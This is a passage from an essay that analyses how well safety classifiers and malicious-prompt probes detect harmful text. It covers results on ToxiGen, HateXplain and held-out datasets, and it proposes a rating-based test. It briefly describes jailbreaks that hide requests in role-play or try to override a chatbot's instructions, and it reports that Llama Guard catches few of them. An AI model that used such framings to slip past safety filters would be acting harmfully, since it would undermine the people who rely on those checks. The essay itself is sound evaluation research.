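| ToxiGen | OpenAI | 0.872 | 5.6% | 33.2% |

The last figure for OpenAI is doubtful. On a balanced set, these error rates would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. If the accuracy and the false-positive rate are right, OpenAI's endpoint missed about 54% of the harmful texts in ToxiGen.

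Perspective missed three quarters of the harmful ToxiGen texts, but many of these misses came from the threshold. Its ROC AUC of 0.829 means it usually scored a harmful text above an acceptable one, even when both scores were low. Arguably, Perspective detected some of the implicit hate and only the threshold was wrong.

The threshold doesn't explain the fall in ROC AUC, though. Perspective scored a random acceptable text higher than a random harmful one 2.8% of the time on Civil Comments and 17.1% of the time on ToxiGen, six times as often. Perspective was trained partly on Civil Comments and learned to score rudeness, whereas ToxiGen's statements are often politely worded. OpenAI's ROC AUC was nearly the same on both datasets, which is weak evidence that its performance carries over. But it ranked about 13% of pairs wrongly on each, even though the raters were unanimous about every text.

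Three raters can label a text unanimously even when a sizable minority of people would disagree. If 80% of people consider a text hateful, three raters will all call it hateful about half the time. Some of the texts may therefore be less clear than they look, but only a large number of such texts could explain error rates this high.

The researchers then took sentences that mentioned a minority group and changed only the group's name to that of the corresponding majority group, such as "gay" to "straight". If a classifier responds only to hatred, a neutral sentence should get about the same score either way. For most minority groups, sentences got higher hate scores when they named the minority instead of the majority, although the differences were often small. For the word "gay", the average difference was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences that named Latino people often scored slightly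 lower than those that named white people. OpenAI's endpoint appeared the least biased overall.

The training data may again be the reason. In HateXplain, another of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral group names were labeled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data could be right about 85% of those sentences by flagging every one.

All five services relied on group names to some extent, although different companies built them. This complicates the natural abstraction hypothesis. Separate systems can converge on the same concept because it describes the world well, or on the same shortcut because their training data share the same skew. Agreement between classifiers doesn't show which of these happened.

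Perspective had improved in at least one respect. Two of the researchers read a sample of the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain and attributed 6% of Perspective's false alarms to a group name in an otherwise neutral sentence, compared with 15% for OpenAI and 27% for Microsoft. Developers can evidently reduce a classifier's reliance on a particular shortcut once someone has found it, but the claim that a classifier has learned a shared concept of harm is about cases that nobody has thought to test yet.

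### Tests on unfamiliar data

The fourth premise is partly true by definition, since someone who can't apply a concept to new examples hasn't learned it. The practical question is whether performance on familiar data predicts performance on unfamiliar data.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the difference for classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules), instructions hidden in emails or web pages, and ordinary prompts. The classifiers were linear probes, which add up weighted signals from inside a language model as it processes a prompt.

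Fomin first tested them in the usual way, with training and test prompts drawn from the same datasets. He then left out one dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the one left out.

| Language model read by the probe | ROC AUC, same datasets | ROC AUC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

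The share of pairs that the Llama probe ordered wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The four probes scored almost the same on the usual test, so the test did not reveal that two of them would do much worse than the others on new data.

Some of this drop is unsurprising, because instructions hidden in an email are an unfamiliar kind of attack for a probe trained without examples of them. But the probe also missed many requests of a kind it had been trained on. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the AdvBench requests when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of the HarmBench requests when HarmBench was left out, even though it had trained on AdvBench.

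Fomin suspected that the probes were partly recognising datasets instead of malicious prompts. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset's style. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. However, when Fomin removed 14 signals that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the ROC AUC on new data barely changed, and he doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap between scores on familiar and new data. The experiment is strong evidence that scores on familiar data can be misleading, but weaker evidence that dataset recognition is the reason.

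Fomin also tested Llama Guard without retraining it. It caught 97.4% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and wrongly flagged 3.0% of benign prompts. This is one of the best results for those who think high agreement shows a shared concept of harm, since Llama Guard did much better than the probe on plainly worded harmful requests. But both datasets are public, so Llama Guard's training data may have included them or similar texts.

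On jailbreaks, Llama Guard's detection rate fell to 28.9%. Many jailbreaks put a harmful request inside a story or role-play, and most people would still recognise the request. Others only try to override a chatbot's instructions and may ask for nothing that Llama Guard's policy prohibits, so the rate is low partly because the test includes prompts that the policy doesn't cover.

Other tests found lower scores on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, and every classifier scored at least 6.5 percentage points lower on the new ones. The new prompts were less explicit, so they may simply have been harder. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 did much worse on hand-written prompts than on public ones.

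A classifier's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues on safety classifiers that judge a text from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Small shifts in these embeddings made accuracy collapse while confidence stayed high. The paper proposes a monitor that raises an alarm when the pattern of scores changes. An alarm suggests that the incoming texts are different, but a company still needs people to label some of them to find out whether the classifier is making more mistakes.

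### What disagreement can and cannot excuse

A classifier's supporters may be too quick to blame its errors on disagreement among people, and its critics may be too quick to count every mismatch with a label as a failure to understand harm. Which of them is right depends on how many people agreed about whether the texts in question were harmful.

On a borderline item, whether the classifier matches the majority judgment is weak evidence about whether it learned a shared concept of harm. If 55% of people call a comment harmful and the classifier passes it, 45% of people agree with the classifier. On an item that 98% of people judge the same way, an error needs an explanation other than human disagreement, such as a different policy, a badly chosen threshold or reliance on a shortcut.

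*Lost in Moderation* gives a rough idea of how many apparent false alarms might come from disagreement over labels. The two readers who checked errors by hand judged 13% of Perspective's apparent false alarms to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 11%. For OpenAI, the figures were 10% and 13%. If all of these labels were debatable, disagreement would account for about a quarter of each service's false alarms. The true share may be lower, because "unsure" also covered cases where the readers couldn't tell why the service had made the error. The readers' agreement had a kappa of about 0.6, so another pair would have produced somewhat different figures.

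### A test that would separate the claims

A test of the concept claim needs new texts, many individual votes on each text, and separate results for clear and borderline items. Evaluators could run it in four steps:

1. Collect or write texts that the classifier's developers can't have used, including pairs in which a small change reverses most people's verdict.
2. Have at least 20 people rate each text, and publish every vote.
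3. Group the texts by vote share, then compare the classifier with a rater left out of the panel in each group.
4. Repeat the comparison on older, public texts with similar vote shares.

Five votes per text would be too few. If 80% of people consider a text harmful, five raters will all say so 33% of the time, and people will seem to agree about the text more than they do. Twenty raters will be unanimous only about 1% of the time.

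The grouping matters because two classifiers can have the same overall accuracy for very different reasons. In this hypothetical test, 800 texts are clear, with 97% of people on one side, and 200 are borderline, with 55% on one side:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear texts that match the majority label | 792 of 800 (99%) | 740 of 800 (92.5%) |
| Borderline texts that match the majority label | 108 of 200 (54%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
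| Accuracy against majority labels | 90% | 90% |
| Average agreement with one person | 87% | 83% |

Nearly all of A's errors are on texts that people disagree about. B makes 60 errors that almost anyone would recognise, but offsets them by predicting narrow majorities well. B may have learned the rating habits of a particular pool of raters, which would help it with borderline texts but not with obvious harm.

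The comparison with older texts tests whether the classifier's accuracy on them carries over to newer ones. If it labels 99% of clear texts correctly in both sets, the claim that it learned a shared concept of harm has passed a serious test. If it labels 99% of the clear old texts correctly but only 80% of the clear new ones, while left-out raters do equally well on both, it has probably learned features of the old data. If it does badly on clear texts in both sets, evaluators should check its policy and threshold before drawing conclusions about what concept it learned.

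Two existing datasets each provide part of this test. HateCheck has clear texts in contrasting pairs, but it deliberately leaves out borderline items, and classifier developers have been able to train on it since 2020. DICES has about a hundred votes per conversation in its smaller set, but it has been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on it too.

*PluriHarms* is newer and has 100 ratings for every prompt. The researchers tested WildGuard, a safety classifier, on it without giving it any example ratings. Its probabilities were off by an average of 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.386 for random guesses. But WildGuard estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful, while the raters judged how harmful it was, so WildGuard could put every prompt in the right order and still have a large error. The published averages also combine prompts that the raters agreed on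 with prompts they disagreed on.

Researchers could use the individual ratings to separate the two, but *PluriHarms* would mostly show how classifiers handle borderline prompts. By design, only about 24 of its 150 prompts come from the three lowest and three highest of the 11 levels of harm. With so few, one error would change a classifier's accuracy on clear cases by about four percentage points.
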